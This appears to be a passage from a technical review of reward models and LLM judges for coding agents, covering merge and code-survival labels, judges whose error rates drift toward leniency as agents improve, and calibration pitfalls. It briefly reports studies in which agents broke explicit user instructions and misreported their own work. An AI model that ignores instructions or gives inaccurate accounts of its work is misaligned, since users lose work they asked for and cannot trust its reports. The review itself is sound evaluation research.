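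All segments that contributed to a pull request share one merge label. If a user asks for a fix, dislikes the result, asks again and merges the second version, the failed first segment counts as a success.

Code survival assigns credit to each segment separately. For a segment s,

survival(s) = Σ (lines of commit c that remain in the final merged change) / Σ (lines that commit c added or modified),

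where both sums run over the segment's commits. Suppose a segment produced two commits of 30 and 10 lines, and the final change contains 24 lines of the first and none of the second. Its survival is 24/40, or 0.6.

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training on this number. The strict version counts only full survival as a success, while the lenient version counts anything from 0.5 up, so 0.6 is a failure under the first and a success under the second. The third version trains the model to predict the fraction itself.

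The formula also penalizes agents for revising their own work. If an agent commits 20 lines and then replaces 10 of them in a second commit, its survival is 20/30 and the segment counts as a failure under the strict version, even if the user keeps everything in the agent's final version.

Most segments have no link to a pull request, so only 9,750 (6%) have a merge label. Only 5,349 (4%) have a survival label, which also requires evidence that the segment created a particular commit, such as git's confirmation message in the tool output or a note crediting OpenHands as co-author. Wang and colleagues left segments unlabeled when the evidence was ambiguous. This makes the labels more reliable, but the labeled segments aren't a random sample. A user who gives up on the agent's work may never open a pull request, so some of the clearest failures probably have no label.

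### Twenty-four behavioral features

To learn from the other segments, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model annotate all of them for 24 features. Thirteen are faults in the agent's work, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests, repeating a failed action three or more times, or adding unrequested functions. Nine describe the user's next message, including its overall sentiment and whether the user corrects the agent, complains, or asks to undo the work. The last two distinguish outside failures, such as a network outage, from technical problems that the agent caused. The model's input included the segment and the user's reply, if there was one, but not what happened to the code.

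The reward model is a version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained to predict the features and, where a label exists, the segment's success. It takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3. Its feature predictions have an average AUC of 0.78, but this measures agreement with o3, not with human reviewers. The model reads up to 64,000 tokens. More than a tenth of the real segments are longer, and for these it drops the beginning, which may include the user's request.

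### Results on real outcomes and on SWE-bench

Wang and colleagues held out 1,547 segments with merge labels, of which 1,083 also had survival labels. They also tested how well the models selected among eight attempts at each of the 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed. They trained the benchmark-only model on 4,238 SWE-Gym trajectories and included the same trajectories in the training data for all the other models.

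| Success label | Training | AUC on that label | AUC on SWE-bench | Best of 8, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Benchmark only | 0.48 | 0.59 | 45.6% |
| Merge | Real segments added | 0.64 | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge | Real segments and features added | 0.58 | 0.64 | 72.1% |
| Survival | Benchmark only | 0.45 | 0.59 | 45.6% |
| Survival | Real segments added | 0.65 | 0.62 | 63.6% |
| Survival, strict | Real segments and features added | 0.69 | 0.62 | 73.8% |
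| Survival, lenient | Real segments and features added | 0.54 | 0.66 | 72.1% |
| Survival, fraction | Real segments and features added | 0.51 | 0.62 | 45.6% |
| None | Random pick | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The strict survival model had the best selection result, capturing 38% of the possible gain on the mixed tasks. Over all 500 tasks, its picks raised the success rate from 73.2% to 77.8%.

The model's predictions on real segments are much less useful. About 54% of the test segments with survival labels count as successes. The model's precision of 0.60 and recall of 0.87 imply that it classified about 62% of these segments correctly and labeled roughly two thirds of the failures as successes.

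Wang and colleagues also tested a rule that submits the first attempt scoring above 0.5. With the strict survival model, this rule took 1.35 attempts on average and beat a random pick by 17.7 points, more than the gain from choosing among all eight. With the benchmark-only model, the rule gained 12.9 points, although choosing among all eight with that model was 12.3 points worse than picking at random. This could happen if only the model's very highest scores were unreliable, but the result is odd and needs confirmation.

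In a last experiment, they fine-tuned an agent on three sets of 3,673 real segments. The original agent solved 233 of the 500 tasks. It solved 231 after training on random segments, 239 after training on the reward model's top-scoring segments, and 252 after training on segments whose code had fully survived. The gain from the reward model's segments is small enough to be chance. The larger gain from the survival labels suggests that survival carries some information about the quality of the work, and that the reward model captured only part of that information.

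### Is benchmark training the problem?

The benchmark-only model's AUCs of 0.45 and 0.48 on real outcomes are best read as no better than chance. OpenHands' blog post *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes the model as worse than random, but these AUCs don't establish that. The 1,547 test segments come from only 386 conversations, and segments from the same pull request share a merge label, so the effective sample is much smaller.

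The cause could be the kind of data or the amount. The benchmark-only model was trained on 4,238 trajectories, and Shum and colleagues found that with fewer than about 5,000, selection can get worse as the number of attempts grows. The benchmark-only model roughly fits that pattern, with a success rate of 49.2% when choosing from two attempts, 44.2% from four and 45.6% from eight.

The result for two attempts is surprisingly bad, 8.6 points below the 57.8% success rate of a random pick. With eight attempts per task, at most four sevenths of the possible pairs contain one success and one failure. If the pairs were random, the model must have preferred the failure in at least 65% of these mixed pairs, which its pooled AUC of 0.59 does not show. A model that had learned nothing would prefer the failure in about half of them, so this one had probably learned to favor a feature that accompanied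 success in its training data but failure here, which can easily happen with few examples.

Benchmark training worked for an earlier OpenHands reward model. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained using only test results. Each step of a successful attempt had a target score of 0.99 raised to the number of steps remaining, so a step 50 actions before the end had a target of about 0.61. Using this model to choose from five attempts raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 66.4%. The model was eight times larger than the 2026 one, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

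Real data doesn't guarantee good selection either. The model trained to predict the survival fraction used all the real segments and all the features, but it selected exactly as badly as the benchmark-only model.

The failure on real outcomes is harder to explain by the amount of training data alone. Adding the 4,266 training segments with survival labels only doubled the number of labeled examples, but it raised the AUC from 0.45 to 0.65. However, the benchmark-only model wasn't trained on any real conversations, and it's unclear how much a larger benchmark collection would have helped. It would help to compare a model trained on the 4,266 survival labels alone with the existing model trained on almost the same number of benchmark trajectories. It would also help to test SWE-RM, which was trained on 100,000 benchmark trajectories, on the same real segments.

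### Faults that predict failed tests but not rejected work

The features were collected mainly for predicting merges. Adding them to the merge model lowered its AUC on that task from 0.64 to 0.58, though part of the drop could be chance. The same change raised the model's selection result on SWE-bench from 57.1% to 72.1%.

A likely reason is that the faults predict test results much better than they predict what happens in real projects. Wang and colleagues compared the success rates of segments with and without each feature. These are some of the differences in percentage points:

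| Feature | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Repeated a failed action | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Misunderstood the request | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| Misplaced or unnecessary files | −2 | −3 | +6 |
| User asked to undo the work | – | – | −13 |

Wang and colleagues' full results don't support their claim that the faults generally remain linked to failure in real use. Eight of the 13 agent faults are associated with slightly higher real-world success, and four of those associations are statistically significant, compared with two in the expected direction. This may be because longer, more ambitious segments give the agent more chances to make mistakes and may also involve work that the user is determined to finish. Whatever the reason, learning to spot incomplete implementations helps a model predict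 which patches will fail tests far more than it helps predict which ones a project will merge.

An outside test suggests the features aren't enough on their own. Yao and colleagues had an LLM judge use them, without the trained reward model, to choose among attempts by two other agents. The judge's picks succeeded 58.4% and 62.0% of the time, compared with 58.6% and 64.5% for random picks.

### Merge and survival as training labels

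Wang and colleagues prefer survival to merging as a label, mainly because the best survival model has an AUC of 0.69 and the matching merge model has 0.58. The OpenHands blog post lists the two figures in one column, but each model was predicting its own label, so the difference may mean only that survival is easier to predict.

Without the features, the two models' AUCs are almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.64. On SWE-bench, where both models are scored against the same test results, the versions with features differ by less than two points, or two to three of the 148 tasks. Without the features, the survival model's lead there is larger, at about ten tasks. Wang and colleagues could have compared the models directly by scoring each against both labels on the 1,083 segments that have both.

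The AUC of 0.69 also depends heavily on how survival is turned into a training label. The lenient version reached only 0.54 and the fraction version 0.51. The paper doesn't state which cutoff defines success in the test data. If it's full survival, the strict model had the advantage of training on the same label it was tested on. Picking the best of three versions by their test results would also slightly inflate the best figure.

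There is still good reason to prefer code survival as a measure. Unlike a merge label, it can distinguish the rejected first attempt from the accepted second one in the same pull request.

### What the labels miss

Many pull requests fail to merge for reasons unrelated to the code. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), 38% of 600 rejected agent pull requests received no meaningful human review, and only 22% were rejected for problems in the code itself. Among unmerged bug fixes in *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), 22.1% were closed because another pull request had solved the issue and 9.2% because of inactivity. The reason for a rejection often can't be determined. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback on 67.9% of the rejected pull requests it examined.

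This limits how accurate any reward model can appear. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) sorted 353 rejections and found an observable agent failure in 35.7%, a process reason such as a duplicate or inactivity in 31.2%, and no identifiable reason in the rest. If every merged patch and every patch rejected for process reasons were sound, a perfect reward model would have a measured AUC of 0.84, by the earlier formula for AUC with wrong labels. If the patches rejected for unknown reasons were also sound, its measured AUC would be 0.68. These assumptions are extreme, and OpenHands users may differ from the projects in that study, but these limits make the merge model's 0.64 look less poor.

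The merge label can also err in the other direction, because it ignores users' own repairs to the agent's code. Survival records the lines they replaced, but it can also be high because nobody checked the code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from developers who publish their coding-agent logs. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines where it wrote more than 99% of the committed code, compared with 55.9% where the user and agent wrote code together. But a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand committed lines in the first group, compared with 0.15 in the second. A reward model trained on survival could learn to favor code that users tend not to check.

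Both labels also cover only the period up to the merge, so they miss bugs that appear later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same repositories. If 5% of human pull requests needed a fix, about 8% of the agents' would. The agent pull requests that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others when they were merged. The clearest warning sign was the number of commits they contained.

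Tracking code for longer still gives an ambiguous measure of success, because a later edit can be an improvement, a repair or part of an unrelated change. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that agent lines were changed or removed at about the same rate as human lines but that defect fixes changed them about 1.5 times as often, according to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). When Rahman and colleagues repeated that design on their own data, the result on defect fixes depended on how they classified the edits. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (κ = 0.38), while LLM classifiers reached a κ of about 0.7.

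The comparison of agents and people also depended on the statistical method. Code by Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when every line counted as independent evidence, but in only three when the method allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. The first result comes from treating thousands of related lines as separate observations. An AUC over segments from a few hundred conversations can similarly look more precise than it is.

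### What users do during a session

SWE-chat records what happens before the code reaches a commit, where Wang and colleagues' survival measure begins. It uses two rates:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines left when the agent finished

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, then replaces 20 of them with new ones, and the user commits 75 of the resulting 100. Its efficiency is 75/120, or 62.5%, but its survival rate is 75/100, or 75%. The survival rate counts only the user's rejections against the agent, while Wang and colleagues' formula also counts the agent's own revisions.

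In SWE-chat, efficiency was 59.4% and survival 65.4%. Users deleted about 30% of what the agents wrote. In a sample of 100 deletions, 92 had no counterpart in the commit, so users seem to have rejected most of the deleted code rather than moved it. These rates cover only the 47.7% of sessions that Baumann and colleagues could match clearly to commits. Efficiency was 44.3% in the April 2026 release, but the collection has since grown from 205 to 707 repositories and includes a wider mix of agents, so the increase doesn't show that agents improved.

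Users' replies provide a label for far more of an agent's work than merges do. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. *The Verification Horizon* found much less criticism among software engineers at Alibaba. Across 125,528 trajectories, 20.0% of replies were negative, 3.5% positive and 76.6% neutral. The gap is partly due to definitions, since SWE-chat counts a change of direction as pushback, while the Qwen Team told the judge in *The Verification Horizon* to choose neutral when in doubt. Positive labels are scarce because satisfied users usually move on to the next task without saying so.

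These labels also contain errors because LLM judges assign them. In SWE-chat, the chosen judge correctly classified messages as pushback or not 79% of the time, while two human annotators agreed on 94% of messages.

The number of corrections can also distinguish agents that end up with similar code. *SWE-Together* (2026) has a simulated user bring requests from real sessions to different agents, then counts how often the user has to correct each agent. It reports this count separately from whether the final code is correct.

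*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what the complaints were about. It covers 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find episodes where a user objected to the agent's work. A second pass discarded almost half of these, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of the sample to be genuine.

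The most common problem, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent broke an explicit instruction. It misreported its own work in 23% and wrote faulty code in 18%, and some episodes had more than one of these problems. A patch can pass every test even if the agent ignored an instruction or misreported its work, so these complaints cover behavior that test labels don't capture. The complaints usually concern wasted effort and lost trust, and only about 9% of episodes involved visible damage to the code or another system.

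A user's complaint is good evidence that something went wrong, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of success. In 91% of the episodes, the log doesn't record whether anyone resolved the problem. Users may have fixed the code themselves, which Tang and colleagues think is especially likely for small bugs in an editor. Training on these replies would therefore teach a reward model more about the problems users mention than about the ones they fix without mentioning.

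Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rated whole SWE-chat sessions from 0 to 100. The average was 73.2, but human annotators agreed only moderately on the same scale, with an intraclass correlation of 0.50, where 1 means identical ratings. The sample is probably also too favorable, because the logging tool publishes a session only when the user commits something. If a fifth of all sessions are missing because the user abandoned the work, and those sessions deserve a zero, the true average would be 58.6.

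## Whether measured accuracy holds when the agent changes

SWE-Critix's 78% accuracy was measured on attempts by a single agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands. Hu and Chong plan to add other language models and scaffolds. Until then, a developer who uses SWE-Critix on a different agent assumes that its error rates stay the same. Most users of reward models and LLM judges make a similar assumption, because new agents appear every few months and few teams label attempts by each one.

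The assumption that measured accuracy holds when the agent changes matters most when a team uses a judge to decide whether to release a new version of its agent. The team runs both versions on the same tasks, has one judge assess all the patches, and releases the new version if it scores higher. Using the same judge makes the comparison fair only if the judge makes the same mistakes about both versions.

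### How a fixed judge can report a false improvement

Let T be the share of successful attempts that a judge accepts and F its false acceptance rate. Its Youden index is then

J = T − F.

If an agent's true success rate is p, the judge reports a success rate of

q = T·p + F·(1 − p) = F + J·p.

Suppose two versions of an agent each succeed on 60% of tasks. With the old version, the judge accepts 90% of successes and 40% of failures, so the measured success rate is 0.54 + 0.16, or 70%. With the new version, the judge still accepts 90% of successes, but it accepts 60% of failures because they look more convincing, so J falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The measured success rate rises 8 points to 0.54 + 0.24, or 78%, although the new version solves no more tasks.

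If T and F were the same for both versions, the reported difference would be J times the true one, so the judge would not report a difference where none existed. With a J of 0.5, a real improvement of 10 points would be reported as 5.

### Stronger agents' failures are harder to recognize

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li measured how much a judge's error rates vary between agents. Three LLM judges assessed patches from 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, seeing only the repository's name, the issue and the patch. All the submissions used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold in which the model works only through a command line. Every agent attempted the same 250 issues, and their success rates ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%. An outage kept a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, out of the main analysis.

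| Judge | False acceptance, median agent | False acceptance, lowest and highest agent | False rejection, median agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash rejected more than nine in ten of one agent's failed patches and one in twenty of another's. Some of that gap arises because the agents failed on different issues, so Li also compared how often the judges accepted each agent's failed patches with how often they accepted other agents' failed patches for the same issue. The judges were more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from a stronger agent. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and this relative false acceptance was 0.83, 0.76 and 0.87 for the three judges. Relative false acceptance was 21 to 26 points higher for the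 stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half.

The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' successful patches, but this increase was smaller, so J fell as agents improved. Weaker agents submitted more empty patches, which are easy to reject, but excluding these only lowered the average correlation to 0.78.

Li repeated the test with eight OpenHands submissions, whose success rates ranged from about 50% to 73%. The average correlation was higher, at 0.94, so the pattern isn't limited to mini-SWE-agent. But Li designed this follow-up after seeing the first results and used the same 250 issues, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds on new tasks.

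A plausible explanation is that a strong agent's wrong patch usually changes the right function and handles the reported case, while a weak agent's may miss the problem entirely. Li didn't test this explanation, but did test whether an agent's final message makes judges more likely to accept a wrong patch. For 21 agents and 100 issues, the judges saw the patch alone, the patch with the agent's own final message, or the patch with that agent's message about a different issue. Adding the agent's own message changed false acceptance by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points for the three judges, and the confidence intervals make an average increase above 3.5 points unlikely.

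That is evidence against the idea that confident closing messages are a major cause of lenient verdicts, at least for a judge that can also read the patch. The experiment doesn't cover the many other claims an agent makes in a full trajectory.

### Whether faulty tests explain the pattern

The reference labels in this study are test results, and an overly strict test could produce the same pattern. If a test rejects some correct patches, strong agents will probably have more correct patches marked as failures. A judge that rightly accepts those patches will appear lenient toward strong agents. Comparing agents on the same issue doesn't remove this problem.

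Li therefore had GPT-5.5 review 489 of the patches. Li gave it the human fix and the tests, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts. Of 175 patches that failed the tests but that most judges accepted, it rated 41 (23%) correct. Of 175 patches that passed but that most judges rejected, it rated 86 (49%) incorrect. Where all three judges agreed with the tests, its rating differed from theirs only about 3% of the time. If GPT-5.5 is right, many of the judges' apparent errors are errors in the labels, especially when the judges seem too strict.

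The pattern across agents held up under this check. Among the failed patches that most judges had accepted, GPT-5.5 was no more likely to call a patch correct if it came from a stronger agent. Adjusting the error rates for its disagreements barely changed the correlation between success rate and false acceptance, from 0.85–0.90 to 0.81–0.89. But GPT-5.5 is another LLM judge, and it could penalize correct patches that differ from the human fix. Li has prepared the same patches for two human reviewers, who have not yet labeled any.

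Web agents provide some evidence, independent of software tests, that an evaluator's accuracy varies with the agent. Li reanalyzed 1,106 expert-labeled trajectories from four agents. All 15 automatic evaluators accepted the strongest agent's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and the weakest agent's less often. With only four agents, this pattern could be a coincidence.

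### Eight upgrades that the tests couldn't establish

Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions from the 35 agents, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. On the tests, nine of the new versions were clearly better (the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero), and the other 11 comparisons were inconclusive.

In eight of the 60 comparisons (three judges on 20 pairs), the judge's confidence interval indicated an improvement that the test results did not establish. In three others, the judge missed a clear improvement. Some of the largest discrepancies occurred when Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to a newer scaffold version and a higher reasoning setting. Its success rate fell by 0.4 points on the tests, but rose by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini and 9.6 according to GPT-6 Sol.

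Some of the improvements the judges reported in these eight cases may be real. In six, the test results leaned the same way as the judge, and 250 issues may have been too few to confirm a gain. The judges were more often overconfident than wrong about the direction of the change.

They also put roughly 86% to 90% of pairs among the 35 agents in the right order. Many of those pairs were far apart, though, while half of the successive versions differed by less than five points.

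On average, the judges' estimates of the difference between two versions were off by 3.8 points, and they would have been further off if two errors hadn't partly canceled. The new versions were about 6 points better on average according to the tests. With a J of about 0.3, a judge with constant error rates would report a gain of only about 2 points, which is 4 too few. But the judges' error rates changed between versions, mostly in the newer version's favor. This added 6.8 points, so the judges overstated the improvement by 2.8 points on average.

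For the same reason, a judge with constant error rates would have made more wrong decisions. In Li's simulations, such judges disagreed with the tests on about a third of comparisons, mainly because they missed real improvements, while the actual judges disagreed on 18%. But the errors cancel only when the new version really is better. When two versions are equally good, there is no real difference to shrink, so any extra leniency shows up in full in the measured difference.

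Agents' habits can also affect a judge's error rates. Li found an example in customer-service conversations, which were labeled by whether the agent left the database in the right state. On retail tasks, GPT-4o did 9 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by that measure, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated it 17.8 points better. The written policy told agents not to call a tool and message the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule an average of about seven times per successful conversation, and GPT-4o about 0.5 times. When GPT-6 Sol rejected successful conversations, it cited the rule for nearly a third of Claude's and none of GPT-4o's.

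The judge may have been right, since its task was to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. Coding judges' verdicts could diverge from test results in the same way if a new agent adds long comments or edits extra files.

### Why reusing calibration made the comparison worse

There is a standard correction for a judge with known error rates. Rearranging the formula for q gives an estimate of the true success rate:

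estimated p = (q − F) / J.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with T and F estimated from human-labeled responses, and explains how to calculate a confidence interval for the result. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones, so J is 0.6. If it accepts 60% of a model's responses, the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%.

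Li labeled the old version's attempts once and reused the resulting T and F for every later version, which saves on expensive labels. With the reused values, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and the correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse.

The reason is in the formula. Let δ be the change in the judged success rate that comes only from the judge treating the new version differently:

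δ = (T_new − T_old)·p_new + (F_new − F_old)·(1 − p_new).

The judge then reports q_new = F_old + J_old·p_new + δ. Applying the old version's correction gives

estimated p_new = (q_new − F_old) / J_old = p_new + δ / J_old.

The correction removes the shrinkage but divides δ by J_old, which is less than 1. In the invented example, the judge's acceptance rate for failures is 20 points higher for the new version than for the old one, and the new version fails 40% of its attempts, so δ is 0.08. J_old is 0.5. The corrected success rate for the new version is (0.78 − 0.40) / 0.50, or 76%, when the true rate is 60%, so the correction increases the false improvement from 8 points to 16.

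The judges' median J on the version pairs was between 0.19 and 0.38, so the division made δ roughly three to five times as large. It also removed the shrinkage, which had been canceling part of δ. Dividing by a small J magnifies sampling noise too, but in simulations with constant error rates the correction multiplied the average error by only about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The increase also depends on the judge. For Claude Opus 5.5, on the patches it had judged before the outage, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

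*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) warns of the same problem when researchers share one calibration between language models, and reports a case on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro where the comparison favored the wrong model. Fiedler recommends checking both J and how much J differs between the models. The second check requires labels for both models, which sharing a calibration was meant to avoid.

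A reward model's scores can be corrected for a new agent's success rate by multiplying the odds. This assumes that the new agent's successes get the same spread of scores as the old agent's successes, and that the same is true of their failures. If a stronger agent's failures score higher than the old agent's, the corrected scores will still be too high.

### Labeling a sample from both versions

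Li recommends using a judge to find comparisons that deserve a closer look, and then labeling both versions' attempts on a random sample of tasks. The judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks can make the estimate slightly more precise:

estimated difference = A + λ·(B − C),

where A is the difference according to the labels in the sample, C is the difference the judge reports on the same sample, and B is the difference it reports on all tasks. The weight λ determines how much the judge counts. Suppose the labels show a gain of 4 points on the sampled tasks, where the judge reports 9, and the judge reports 7 on all tasks. With λ at 0.2, the estimate is 4 + 0.2 × (7 − 9), or 3.6 points. Because the sample is random, B and C are equal on average, so the judge's leniency toward either version doesn't bias the result.

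But the judge only slightly reduces the number of labels needed. With 80 labeled tasks, the average 95% interval was 14.9 points wide using the labels alone and 14.2 points wide using the judge's verdicts as well. Setting λ to 1, which gives the judge full weight, widened it to 19.8 points. Two versions of an agent mostly solve the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few where their results differ, and the judge's verdicts track those differences poorly.

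Small improvements therefore require many labels. Li considers two versions of an agent whose results differ on 25% of 500 tasks and whose success rates differ by five percentage points. Without a judge, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires 305 labeled tasks. A judge as informative as the typical one for web agents reduces this to 276. The coding judges were less informative. Their median correlation between judged and actual differences was 0.21, which gives about 299 labeled tasks under Li's formula.

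If a benchmark has tests, a team can run them on every patch. Sampling is more useful when experts must supply the labels, but they would still have to review up to 160 patches for a sample of 80 tasks.

### A reward model tested on two Claude agents

Reward models have a different weakness from prompted judges, because they can learn cues that happen to indicate success for the agents in their training data. Wang and colleagues tested their OpenHands reward models for this on four attempts per task from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, separately, four from Claude Opus 4.5. The figures are percentage points above or below a random pick, for tasks with both successful and failed attempts.

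| Training | Sonnet 4.5, best of 4 | Opus 4.5, best of 4 | Both agents, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Real outcomes added | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Real outcomes and behavioral features, strict survival | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Real outcomes and behavioral features, lenient survival | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Real outcomes and behavioral features, survival fraction | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

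The model trained on outcomes alone was the best of the five on Sonnet's attempts but much worse than chance on Opus's. The strict model with behavioral features gained on both. Wang and colleagues conclude that the features make a reward model less dependent on any one agent.

The individual gains are small. At most 148 tasks had mixed results, so a gain of 2.6 points amounts to at most four tasks. The pattern across the five models is more convincing. The two without features lost 8 to 9 points on Opus, while the three with features stayed within 3 points of a random pick.

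The survival-fraction model did slightly better than chance on each agent separately but 12.3 points worse when it chose among both agents' attempts (last column). Errors in ranking one agent's attempts can't explain that, so the model must have favored the wrong agent.

If this model and the benchmark-only model nearly always submitted the weaker agent's attempts, that agent succeeded on about 46% of these tasks. A random pick succeeded on 58%, so always submitting the stronger agent's attempts would have succeeded on about 70%, close to the best reward model's 73.8%. Most of the 15.9-point gain would then come from telling the two agents apart, which doesn't help a developer choosing among attempts by one agent. Comparing the reward model with a rule that always submits Opus's attempt would show whether this is the case.

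### SWE-RM and checklists on newer agents

Yao and colleagues ran several existing methods on two models released after SWE-RM, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model used mini-SWE-agent to attempt every SWE-bench Verified task eight times. A tie means two or more attempts shared the highest score.

| Selection method | Nemotron 3 Ultra, success | Nemotron 3 Ultra, ties | Qwen 3.6 27B, success | Qwen 3.6 27B, ties |
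|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 58.6% | – | 64.5% | – |
| OpenHands critic from 2025, first 80 steps | 59.6% | 2.0% | 64.6% | 1.0% |
| SWE-RM | 61.6% | 17.8% | 67.6% | 18.0% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 62.8% | 57.2% | 65.6% | 88.8% |
| Checklist written after seeing the attempts | 63.4% | 56.8% | 69.4% | 31.4% |
| Perfect pick | 76.2% | – | 78.6% | – |

SWE-RM improved on a random pick by about 3 points with each agent, or 17% and 22% of the possible gain. In its original evaluation, it added 10.4 and 7.6 points with the two Qwen3-Coder agents. The drop isn't due to the change of agent alone. The original tests used 32 attempts instead of eight, which gives a reward model more to choose from, and they used the OpenHands scaffold instead of mini-SWE-agent.

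SWE-RM may well do worse with unfamiliar agents, as Yao and colleagues suggest, but their comparison doesn't show it. SWE-RM trailed their method by 6.0 points on Nemotron and only 3.8 on Qwen, which is closer to the Qwen models in SWE-RM's training data. However, SWE-RM's gain over a random pick was almost identical for the two agents. The gap was larger on Nemotron because their method gained more there.

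Shum and colleagues' results also suggest that familiarity with the agent isn't the only factor. When they varied the ratio of successes to failures in training, all five reward models had an AUC 0.04 to 0.05 lower on Qwen3-Coder-Max than on the weaker Qwen3-Coder-Flash, even though both agents had contributed training data. That fits Li's finding that a stronger agent's successes and failures are harder to tell apart, but pooled AUC also depends on how much task difficulty varies for each agent.

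Agentic Rubrics, the checklist method, captured 24% of the possible gain on Nemotron and 8% on Qwen, far below the 63% and 56% in its original study. In that study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklists and GPT-5 graded the patches, whereas here each agent's own model did both. The original study found that checklists written by weaker models worked badly, so the change of judge is a more likely cause of the drop than the change of agent. The checklist rarely identified a single best patch for Qwen, with ties on 89% of tasks. The OpenHands critic had almost no ties and still barely beat a random pick, so ties don't fully explain the weak results.

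### Judging lessons that don't transfer

Yao and colleagues' own method, Contextual Early Reward, scores attempts before they finish. The agent produces eight partial attempts of 20 steps each. An LLM judge writes weighted criteria, scores the attempts against them, and lets the agent continue from the best ones. After a set number of rounds, the agent completes the attempt with the highest score. The judge also receives lessons from other tasks, which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote by studying groups of attempts that the judge had ranked badly. The researchers kept a lesson only if it improved the judge's ranking of those attempts.

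The method reached success rates of 67.6% with Nemotron and 71.4% with Qwen when given 60 steps before the final choice. With Nemotron, it used about a third as many tokens as generating eight full attempts and scoring them with SWE-RM. These rates measure the judge's accuracy only indirectly, because the method also creates new attempts from promising beginnings. More than half of the lessons it retrieved came from the same repository as the task, so it may work less well on an unfamiliar project.

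The effect of the lessons depended on which agent they came from. On a sample of 100 tasks, giving Nemotron's judge the lessons from Qwen's attempts raised the success rate by 1 or 2 points, while giving Qwen's judge the lessons from Nemotron's attempts lowered it by 5 to 7 points. The sample is small, but the loss appeared at all four step limits. Advice about recognizing a weaker agent's mistakes may mislead a judge when the agent is stronger.

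### Agents that change during training

Reinforcement learning continually changes the agent, so a judge that was accurate at the start may become less accurate as training continues. Yao and colleagues based the criteria for their training runs on earlier attempts with known test results. The judge's scores agreed with the tests 72.9% of the time on pairs of those attempts held out from the final tuning, compared with 60.9% during training.

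Some of that drop would be expected even with an unchanged agent, because some attempts in the held-out pairs also appeared in the pairs used for tuning, so 72.9% overestimates accuracy on new attempts. Yao and colleagues also attribute some of the drop to changes in the agent's behavior since the earlier attempts. Labeling a few new attempts from the starting agent and a few from the trained one would separate the two causes. It would also show whether the judge rated the agent's failures more favorably as the agent improved.
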